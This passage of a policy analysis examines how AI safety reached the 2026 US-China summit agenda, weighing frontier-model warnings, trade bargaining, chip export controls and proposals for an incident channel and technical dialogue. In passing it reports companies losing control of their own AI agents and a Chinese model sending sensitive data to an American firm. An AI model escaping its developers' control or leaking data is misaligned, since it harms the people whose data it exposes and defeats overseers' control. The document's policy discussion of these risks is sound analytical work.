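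The governments thus chose the least demanding request. A ban would have required definitions and verification would have required access to each other's companies, while a channel only requires somebody to answer it. Officials looking for a result to announce at a summit could have settled on a channel even if they had never read Amodei or listened to Altman.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump publicly rejected the warnings in the same month. Stan noted that Trump called fears of AI a hoax on Truth Social. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) described "a storm of Truth Social posts" by Trump about AI in the week after Amodei's essay. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and argued that slowing down would help China catch up.

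This is strong evidence that the warnings had not persuaded Trump, or at least that he did not want people to think they had. He had noticed them but responded by defending the race. Bessent said in November that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, but cabinet members often credit the president with their own projects. Even if Bessent meant it literally, Trump could have given that instruction in May, long before Amodei's essay.

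Trump's posts don't rule out that the warnings influenced his officials. Bessent, who proposed the channel, took the dangers of AI more seriously in public than Trump did. But he responded rather coolly to the companies' warnings. When Axios asked him about executives who said they could lose control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." He said that the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility, although the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns. In that interview he treated the warnings as a reason for the companies to be careful, not as the reason for an agreement with China.

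The companies did have access to the summit itself, since Altman, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the state dinner for Xi. Amodei was apparently not invited, since Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) reported beforehand that Altman would be going instead. But the United States had already made its proposal before the dinner, so the guest list is little evidence of who influenced the proposal.

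### The reasons officials gave

On 20 September Bessent gave reporters a general reason for the channel. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, as with any activity that crosses borders. In Sedensky's report, he does not mention Hugging Face, Anthropic or any other incident. Xinhua reported only that Bessent and Vice Premier He had discussed issues "relating to AI". Bessent's November speech was also general, describing a dialogue meant to "guard against shared risks".

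He was more specific in an interview that Axios published on 3 October. He said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this was one development that had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". Brown's report links the claim to a threat report that Anthropic published in September. Trent dates the threat report to the days before Amodei's essay, so Chinese officials could have known about the leak when they came to New York.

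The leak would have worried Beijing even if it had no concern about runaway AI, because it had learned that a Chinese product was passing some of its closely guarded data to an American company that regards China as a rival. The leak is also a good example of an incident that one country may discover before the other. If Anthropic could see the data arriving, an American official with a channel to Beijing could have warned the Chinese about it.

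Bessent's remark about the Kimi leak described what he thought Chinese officials had learned about their own open models, which he called nearly as powerful as American ones and "without guardrails". He did not say that the leak had led either government to propose or accept the channel. His description of the models suits an American negotiator because it makes them part of the problem that China has to help solve. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed his account. The remark is therefore some evidence that an incident made Beijing more willing to talk about AI risk, but it is little help in establishing where the channel came from.

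Roytburg saw another possible sign of outside influence in Xi's promise at the White House to keep AI "always under human control", which closely resembled language used at a Security Council briefing the day before. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, had called there for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister had also spoken of human control. Xi probably did not borrow the phrase from them, because China had accepted similar words about nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 and Chinese officials would normally have prepared his remarks well before the briefing.

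### The decision to talk and the design of the channel

The two governments decided in May to talk, so the summer's events cannot explain that decision. Washington think tanks treated the September meeting as settled before it took place. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, called it the "September AI Dialogue" in its full title. At most, the incidents and warnings discouraged either side from postponing the meeting again.

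The idea of a channel did not come from the incidents or warnings either. Officials had been discussing one since before the Beijing summit, and the consultant Paul Triolo had suggested that the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism", according to Brookings. The idea was already available when Bessent went to New York.

The incidents could have helped Bessent choose an alert line over other options. His plan in May would have required the two governments to agree on how companies protect and release their models. After the summer, he could point to cases in which a respectable company had lost control of its own agents. An alert line suits such cases better than a rule about criminals. Bessent's mention of uncontrolled agents fits this explanation, as does his later emphasis on incidents with each country's own models. The Chinese side seems to have had similar cases in mind,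 judging from Yuyuan Tantian's interest in loss of control.

This is still an inference from the channel's purpose. The need for a quick and easy result would explain the choice equally well, and both could have mattered. Without the break-ins that summer, the two governments would probably still have met in September and might well have agreed on some kind of emergency line. The result would probably have been the same without Amodei's essay or the Security Council briefing.

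The incidents may have more influence on the rules for using the channel. On 3 October, a week after the two governments announced the channel, Brown reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a process for the governments to notify each other when something goes wrong. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit, but Brown's account suggests that the governments had agreed to set up a channel without working out what to send over it. Cases that companies disclosed after 24 September came too late to have prompted the agreement, but they could still affect those rules.

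## The view that Beijing's aims and trade bargaining put AI on the agenda

The Chinese government had been calling for international rules on AI since 2023. From late 2025, it and the Trump administration also wanted a calmer relationship and agreements to announce. On this view, Trump and Xi would eventually have taken up AI safety even without Mythos or the summer's accidents. These motives explain well why Beijing accepted talks and why the talks continued despite new American limits on chips, but they explain the timing poorly. Most of them already existed in 2025, when the two governments held no talks on AI.

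### Beijing's position before Mythos

In October 2023, a month before Woodside, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is almost what Xi said at the White House three years later. It proposed that countries work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, much as Bessent did in May 2026. It also asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, a phrase that later appeared in the American readout from Lima.

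In the same document, the ministry opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American export controls. Chinese leaders have since often paired calls for AI safety with that complaint. In July 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and, in the next sentence, objected to "overstretching the national security concept" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*).

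Xi's remarks on risk became stronger in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top officials. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies. These points took up one paragraph of the report, and most of the rest was about catching up, including in advanced chips, and using AI in industry.

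In a DigiChina forum, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, specialists disagreed about how much this meant. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks unprecedented before, but that Xi had not named a specific risk. Singer thought the remarks were Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. Xinhua's summary did not mention chatbots or AGI, and the invited lecturer specialised in computer vision, an older branch of the field. Toner's observation is a good reason not to read the remarks as a sign that Xi fears runaway AI, although he might have discussed it in passages that Xinhua did not publish.

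Xi mentioned loss of control at another Politburo session in January 2026, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. That was three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it is the best evidence that concern in Beijing did not begin with the model. But Xi was talking about future technologies in general. In July 2026, two months after the Beijing summit, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier remark by him about losing control of AI specifically, and by July Mythos could have influenced him too.

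Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gave DigiChina an explanation based on China's progress in AI rather than on a shock. While Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. As the gap narrowed, they had more reason to take those dangers seriously and to show other countries that they did.

### Scientists and unofficial talks

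A small group of Chinese scientists began raising concerns about AI safety in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They later gained allies with access to the leadership. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes gave prominent roles to Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

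Some of the experts' language may have reached Xi. ChinaTalk noticed that Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response resembled documents that the new institute had circulated at the Paris summit two months earlier. But Wagner and Zhou found similar ideas in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a revised national emergency plan, so Xi's speechwriters could have taken them from ordinary government documents.

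Chinese and foreign experts also kept meeting while their governments did not. In October 2023 Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and others. The group had met five times by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Another Tsinghua University publication describes quiet meetings between Chinese and American experts on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. They worked on definitions and on measures to build confidence between the two countries.

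Geopolitechs, whose author took part in some of these exchanges, reported in early May that American experts wanted incident reporting and cross-border information sharing. Some suggested that both countries build an emergency off switch into their most advanced systems. Experts were therefore discussing something like the September channel before the summer's accidents. Some Chinese participants feared that joint testing would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Others thought that the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large.

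These contacts probably made official talks easier to arrange, but there is little sign that they prompted the talks. Kelly and colleagues went to China only about two weeks before the summit to make what they called "the American case" on loss of control. The Treasury official put AI on the summit agenda at around the same time, on 24 April. Six days later, Xue joined American scholars at a Capitol Hill event on existential risk, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the event, is a critic of the administration and unlikely to have influence with Trump.

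### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported. A year later, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No major Western democracy joined, Roytburg noted. The members say they want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair.

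Much of China's offer at the launch was practical. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years and said 30 countries would get a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that WAICO was a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She wanted to see a wider range of members before calling it a success. In a Brookings discussion, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) also saw an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

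WAICO shows that Beijing wanted a leading role in AI governance well before Mythos, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing wanted to talk to Washington. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts worried that a two-country arrangement would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries. A government that cared only about its standing with those countries might have preferred to let the Americans refuse talks and take the blame.

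Talks with Washington do give China another kind of standing, as an equal. Bessent called the two countries "the two AI superpowers", which *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, interprets as the first public American acknowledgement that China was a peer. That is a generous reading, since Bessent also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

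### Fear of losing control, or a wish for standing

Xi's request for human control could come from fear that AI will escape human control, from a wish to look responsible, or from both. Either motive would lead to the same public speeches. The word "control" is also ambiguous. Arcesati pointed out that in Chinese policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

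China's actions at home are more informative, particularly when they require some sacrifice and few foreigners are watching. There is some evidence of real concern. In 2026 China's main AI standards body set up a safety group, and a state-backed testing institution widened its tests to include the risks of the most advanced models, according to AI Safety in China. These technical steps bring Beijing little prestige abroad. But an earlier issue of AI Safety in China described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI, which it considered unlikely to happen soon, and ranked it a medium-to-low priority for that reason.

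Open-weight models could provide a better test. They have made Chinese AI popular around the world, so China would lose influence by holding back a dangerous one. Xi was still encouraging open source in July. Arcesati could not tell whether the restrictions Beijing was reportedly considering reflected fear of the models themselves or of losing Chinese know-how. If the restrictions applied only to foreigners, Beijing would probably be protecting know-how. If Beijing also kept a model from Chinese users until the developer had fixed a dangerous ability, that would be good evidence of concern about safety.

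The dialogue with the United States could also help show whether Beijing is worried about loss of control or is mainly interested in standing. A worried government would want technical experts in the talks and would sometimes report its own companies' failures, while one interested mainly in standing would be content with the announcement. China reportedly asked for technical talks in July, which is mildly encouraging, but there is no public record of it using the incident channel.

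So far there is stronger evidence that Beijing wants standing than that it fears losing control of AI. Some influential Chinese scientists have that fear, and Xi has adopted some of their language, but no known Chinese policy gives up anything substantial because of it. Either motive would have been enough for Beijing to agree to talks, so which was stronger hardly matters in explaining how AI got onto the agenda.

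### The truce and the need for results

Washington had reasons to talk that had little to do with AI. Trump escalated the trade war in 2025, and China responded with export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Each government had shown that it could hurt the other, and they reached a truce late that year. In September 2026, Trump and Xi extended it by two months, until January, the Associated Press reported.

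The administration had an obvious use for a friendly subject such as AI safety, because it wanted to keep relations with China calm and protect the trade deal. In December 2025 it paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, because officials feared that sanctions would damage the deal, according to CSIS.

Trump and Xi also needed results to announce at their summits. They met once in 2025 but planned up to four meetings in 2026. The September announcements included the AI channel, a new Board of Trade, continued work on tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American coal and an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. An AI dialogue suited such a list because it did not require either president to cut a tariff, buy anything or ask a legislature for approval.

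The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, saw AI as "at best a political endorsement to dress up diplomatic achievements", in the words of Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). The paper also describes a view at the Council on Foreign Relations that China joins such talks to delay being cut off from American technology and to buy time to catch up. The paper itself argues that regular communication is worth having even without agreements.

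The need for results helps explain why the two governments chose a dialogue and a channel over anything more demanding. It does less to explain why they chose AI, because they could have chosen fentanyl, student visas or another soybean purchase instead.

### The chips China could buy but didn't

If AI safety was part of a bargain, chips were the obvious thing for China to want in return. American rules ban sales of the most advanced ones. In December 2025 Trump surprised many people by signalling that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one step below its Blackwell line. By the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each.

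Nvidia had delivered none of the chips when the Fudan researchers wrote in late May. They were still held up on 19 September, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Trump told reporters that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". CSIS also attributed the delay to Chinese restrictions. The Fudan researchers instead blamed the American terms. Rules issued in January give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which the researchers said made the Chinese fear tampering and hidden back doors.

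Both explanations are probably right. Beijing had resisted buying American chips before those rules existed. In September 2025 its internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Chinese chipmakers supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators (the chips that do most of the computing for AI) shipped in China in 2025, and large imports of H200s would take business from them. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) said export controls were absent from the May summit partly because getting relief from them had become less urgent for Beijing.

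Yet looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. China could ask for them and still refuse the H200 without contradicting itself. The Fudan researchers wrote that Beijing was unlikely to accept conditional approvals as a substitute for fair access to the market. Beijing may want Washington to drop the principle that the US can decide what China buys, or it may want better chips than the H200.

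In November, however, Washington tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that officials considered those five countries especially likely to be used as a route to forbidden buyers.

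The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department, the Treasury, was therefore tightening chip controls while leading the talks on AI risk. He was well placed to trade one for the other, but there is no public sign that he tried.

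### Whether AI talks advanced when chip talks did

Progress on chips mostly did not come with progress on safety cooperation, as it should have if the two governments were exchanging one for the other.

| Date | Chips | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi discuss Nvidia chips in Busan | No talks agreed |
| December 2025 | Trump signals that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | No talks agreed |
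| May 2026 | About ten Chinese companies have approval to buy, but no chips arrive | China announces an agreement to hold talks |
| September 2026 | Xi wants looser controls; none announced | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access and exports through other countries | Xi asks for closer coordination; Bessent reports an agreement on military decisions |

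The United States made its largest concession on chips in December 2025, but it led to no known talks on AI. When the two countries reached their clearest agreement on AI in September, China had received no known relief. The strongest evidence that chips and AI talks were linked comes from May, when reports of the approvals appeared during the summit. But if the United States offered the H200s in exchange for talks, China agreed to the talks without taking the chips.

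November is harder to judge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes the contrast between the reported agreement on military AI and the new restrictions. The restrictions did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, but they may have made Beijing less willing to hold or announce the dialogue session due that month, though no official has said so. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs to test the wider détente.

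The record counts against a direct exchange of AI talks for chips, but five dates cannot rule out a looser connection. Beijing may have seen the talks as a way to build good relations, which it hoped would help it get chips later.

### Trading chips for safety

Some people have considered a deliberate trade in which the United States would ease its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer calls this "chips for safety" and argues that Washington should reject it, as it did in 2024. Neither government appears to have proposed such a trade publicly.

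The best argument for the trade is that China has repeatedly asked for chips, and safety measures could slow its companies down. Without something in return, Beijing has little reason to accept limits from the country that restricts its hardware. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts doubt that American safety proposals are about shared security while those restrictions keep tightening. The Fudan researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI talks, since anyone can see whether a shipment arrives. Opponents of the controls, such as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, add that the controls push China to make its own chips. If so, an American offer to ease them may matter less to Beijing in a few years than it does now.

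The main problem with the trade is that the United States would give up hardware it could not take back in exchange for Chinese promises about what happens inside China's laboratories, which are much harder to check than a hardware delivery. With more computing power, Chinese companies could also build more capable models, so the trade might increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

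Singer makes a different objection, that both countries already have an interest in managing extreme risks and so can talk about testing without either making concessions to the other. On this argument, concessions would teach Beijing to demand them in return for precautions it needs anyway. The events of September support Singer's argument for a channel and a dialogue. They offer little evidence of whether China would accept burdensome limits without getting anything in return, because nobody is known to have asked it to.

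A president might also be unable to keep the American side of the bargain. Tang reported that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. Chinese analysts already doubt that American promises would survive a change of government. The H200 experience suggests that Washington would have to offer much better chips, or easier terms, to get anything in return.

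### Why the talks did not start in 2025

Beijing wanted almost all the same things in 2025 as in 2026. Xi warned the Politburo about AI risks in April 2025, Li proposed WAICO in July, and the chip dispute was already well under way. The truce followed in the autumn. If these motives were enough to start the talks, they should have started then.

A good reply is that China was more willing than Washington to discuss AI safety. Li said at the opening of the World AI Conference in July 2025 that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus", according to SpaceDaily. In Busan, Xi named AI as a field for cooperation. The Trump administration was mocking the idea of AI safety, and there was no comparable obstacle on the Chinese side.

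But "willing" may be too strong a word, and it is safer to say that Beijing was open to an invitation. Li was addressing the world, and Xi did not mention risk in Busan. Beijing does not appear to have asked publicly for a second round of the Geneva talks in 2025, and when Washington wanted talks in 2026, China took months to decide whom to send.

The reply also weakens much of the argument, because if Washington was the side that changed, Mythos explains the change better than trade does. Some of the trade motives grew stronger, because the truce made a series of summits possible and the summits needed results. But the truce had been in place for more than five months when the Treasury official mentioned AI safety on 24 April. Officials from the two countries met during that time, including in Paris in March, and are not known to have discussed AI safety.

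Trump's trip was originally planned for a date before Mythos, which allows a rough test of this view. The truce was already in force, the chip dispute was unresolved and Beijing was open to talks, yet no official appears to have put AI safety on the agenda for the original date.

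## Whether leaders' attention makes binding cooperation more likely

Trump and Xi's attention has made talks between their officials more likely, but there is little sign that it has brought a binding agreement closer. Neither government is known to have proposed one. Even most people who want the presidents more involved do not expect a treaty soon. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether small steps now will make firmer commitments possible later or take their place.

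### From attention to compliance

Several things have to happen before a president's interest in AI safety becomes a rule that somebody obeys:

- Attention: the leaders talk about the subject, in public or with each other.
- Instruction: each leader tells particular officials to work on it and gives them authority to settle something.
- Negotiated text: the officials agree on the same words.
- Legal obligation: both governments accept those words as binding under international law.
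- Compliance: each government makes its own agencies, companies and armed forces do what it promised.

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a short text about the dialogue and the incident channel, but it has no legal force. EconoTimes reported that Bessent says Trump directed the dialogue. No similar order from Xi is public, but Vice Premier He is very unlikely to have discussed AI in New York without one.

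Paying attention to an issue demands almost nothing of a leader. Giving officials an instruction demands a little more, because it takes up their time and ties the leader to the result. To negotiate a useful text, officials also have to understand the technology and be able to commit their governments. Asia Society expects trouble at this stage, arguing that when leaders endorse talks without capable agencies behind them, they get "a channel rather than a process". A legal obligation requires both governments to prefer being bound to staying free. To comply with it, they need control over their own companies and some way of checking on each other.

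### The hopeful view

One argument for relying on the leaders is that many agencies in each government have a stake in AI, and none of them can commit the others. In China, Xi has concentrated power at the top, so officials are unlikely to depart from an agreed position without approval from above. Seth Center, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, complains in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. Xi can change the agreed position, which is another reason to involve him. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing says in the same article that China might be ready to set up a Communist Party "leading group" on AI. Xi often chairs such groups, which make decisions for several agencies.

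Leaders' words can also protect officials who want to act. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls this "top-cover" in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. He wanted the two presidents to affirm in September that catastrophic risks from AI require talks between their countries. An American official would have needed such cover in an administration that had mocked AI safety a year earlier. Chinese officials now have some cover too. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi said that the key to keeping up momentum in relations was "concrete action" to carry out what he and Trump had agreed.

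Summits also create deadlines. American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington. They got only part of a trade meeting, and might not have had even that without the deadline. A deadline seems to have worked less well in November, when no exchange is known to have taken place.

Some advocates have appealed to Trump's ambitions. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that an "AI deal" with China could define the legacy of a president who had vowed to be a peacemaker. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that Trump and Xi should both get the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal, which he thought would fit in "a one-page document". The Lima agreement was a single sentence and took more than a year to negotiate, so even a one-page deal could take a long time.

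Others wanted AI near the top of the agenda. Before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander listed the columnist Thomas Friedman and the author Sebastian Mallaby among those urging the two countries to cooperate. David Meale, formerly the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy in Beijing, wanted AI governance to be "a defining issue for the summit". The professors S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang pointed out that a cyberattack on Chinese factories could disrupt the world economy as the COVID pandemic did.

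The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, had the most detailed plan for September. It asked for five results:

- a "red phone" for urgent concerns about AI safety;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down;
- a working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public;
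- a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control.

The governments agreed to the channel and to another exchange in November, but announced none of the rest. The most important omission is a definition of "genuine security threat", which would have been the first step towards a limit on AI development. The phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from ordinary competition. The broadcaster also demanded that the United States first show that any rules applied equally to American companies.

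One objection to this plan is that the two countries don't trust each other. The Center for American Progress replies that self-interest is enough, because the Communist Party wants to stay in power and an AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten its rule even if an American company had built it. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But Wagman says a country has reason to hold back only if it is confident that the other is held back too. Self-interest may therefore be enough to get the two governments to meet, but they would need a way to check each other's compliance before they accepted a limit.

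Another objection concerns bargaining power. A columnist for Townhall (2026), a conservative website, argued on the first day of the Beijing summit that the Geneva talks had failed because the United States had no leverage, but that it now had some. Bessent similarly said the Americans could hold talks because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture* objects that a lead can shrink or disappear, which would change the basis for the talks. A strong American position may also put Beijing off. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" imposed on China in the 19th century. If Zhao is right, the best time for a binding agreement would be when the two countries are nearly level, but that is also when each would be most afraid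 of falling behind.

Some of the optimists think time is short for a different reason. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, governments can still shape frontier AI work because only about two dozen companies and laboratories in the two countries do it and most have ties to the state, but this will get harder as commercial networks grow. Having so few developers makes rules easier to apply, but it helps less with open-weight models, which thousands of other people can alter once a company has published them.

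Most of those who hold the hopeful view expect leaders to get their officials to negotiate a text, but not a legally binding one, at least for now. The Center for American Progress told readers not to expect a treaty from the September talks, and Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term. Both hope early exchanges will prepare the way for more.

### The modest view

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment want the two governments to exchange technical knowledge without negotiating limits, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings. They think the leaders' main job is to authorise the talks and send the right people.

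In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. The most important decisions would be domestic, but the talks would help each government make better decisions and give it some idea of the other's precautions. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival is racing ahead with no safeguards, which is a reason to race too.

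The United States would benefit if Chinese companies tested their models better, because an accident or attack involving a Chinese model could harm Americans. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that Chinese companies' tests for the most extreme dangers were far below the American standard. Chinese companies were busy complying with their government's many rules, while American companies faced few and had put more effort into voluntary testing. Americans could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of registering and testing models by law. Sheehan thinks China managed this without slowing innovation dramatically.

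Singer would begin with how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem before release. He sees more Chinese interest in this now than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has since developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks cover a short list of dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would also discuss the security of open-weight models, but would not press China to stop publishing them, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. They reject treating the dialogue as arms control, and do not think it should aim even for "shared norms".

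The danger is that a country that learns how to test for a harmful ability also learns something about how to build it. Sheehan accepts this and proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Those numbers are invented, and officials could rarely measure either effect beforehand. When in doubt, Sheehan would have them discuss general approaches to testing rather than specific techniques. Singer would forbid some exchanges, including the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive information and specialist knowledge of biology.

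Chinese officials could also say that they take a risk seriously and then do nothing about it. Sheehan replies that the talks do not depend on believing them, because a long technical conversation usually makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. That is a fair point about experts who can speak freely, but Center's complaint about scripts suggests that American officials may not meet many of them. A government can also understand a danger and still decide to run the risk.

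Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who worked on chip controls, thinks the United States should seek agreements that constrain China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on its own. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that the two governments would first have to rebuild a minimum of trust. They would model any understanding on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that neither government's restraint depended on the other's, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

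If they are right about Lima, though, it is a model only for promises to do what each government would do anyway, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A government asked to delay a valuable AI model will want to know that its rival is delaying too, and parallel action does not provide that assurance. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" if the technology develops in dangerous ways.

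Supporters of this view therefore expect leaders' attention to produce instructions and perhaps a little agreed text. They don't consider it a failure if progress stops there, because a government can follow good safety practices without a legal obligation. Sheehan calls a binding agreement a bonus.

### What the talks could cover

Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve topics for official talks from 1 to 5, both for their value in reducing serious risks and for the chance of progress. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was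 more optimistic about nearly every topic.

Thirteen people chosen largely through Kimmel's own contacts cannot represent two professions, but the gap between the groups is still interesting because the more pessimistic group had negotiated with Chinese officials. The topics that scored best on both measures combined were AI's potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel proposes starting with a working group on one or two such topics. He also wants Washington to invite public comments from companies and scientists, as it did for the Board of Trade.

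Other specialists have proposed both less and more. In *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro argued that the two countries could report incidents and test models together without having the same laws. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested non-binding safety guidelines, and the consultant Paul Triolo wanted the governments to define "red lines" in areas such as hacking and autonomous weapons. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Emily Otto called for the United States to set an example by forbidding its companies from fully automating AI research.

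The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Proposal | Supporters | What it would cost the governments |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ways of testing models | Singer; Sheehan; MacCarthy and Schonander | Some technical knowledge |
| Share limited information about misuse and incidents | Chan; Castro | Some secrecy and embarrassment |
| Publish research on controlling AI | Center for American Progress | Possibly a commercial advantage |
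| Define the threats that would justify slowing down | Center for American Progress | Little at first, but pressure to act later |
| Agree on red lines | Triolo | Some freedom for spies and armed forces |
| Constrain AI development in both countries | McGuire | Some of the abilities each is racing to build |

The first three proposals could work without a binding agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain by publishing its research on control even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use it to make their models safer. But under the last two, a country that kept to its limits while the other cheated could lose a military or economic advantage.

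### The sceptical view

Sceptics doubt that the leaders' interest can overcome the rivalry between their countries. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News after the September summit that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also proclaimed AI's value in global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Her point was that each side wants to win, and most serious precautions would slow it down.

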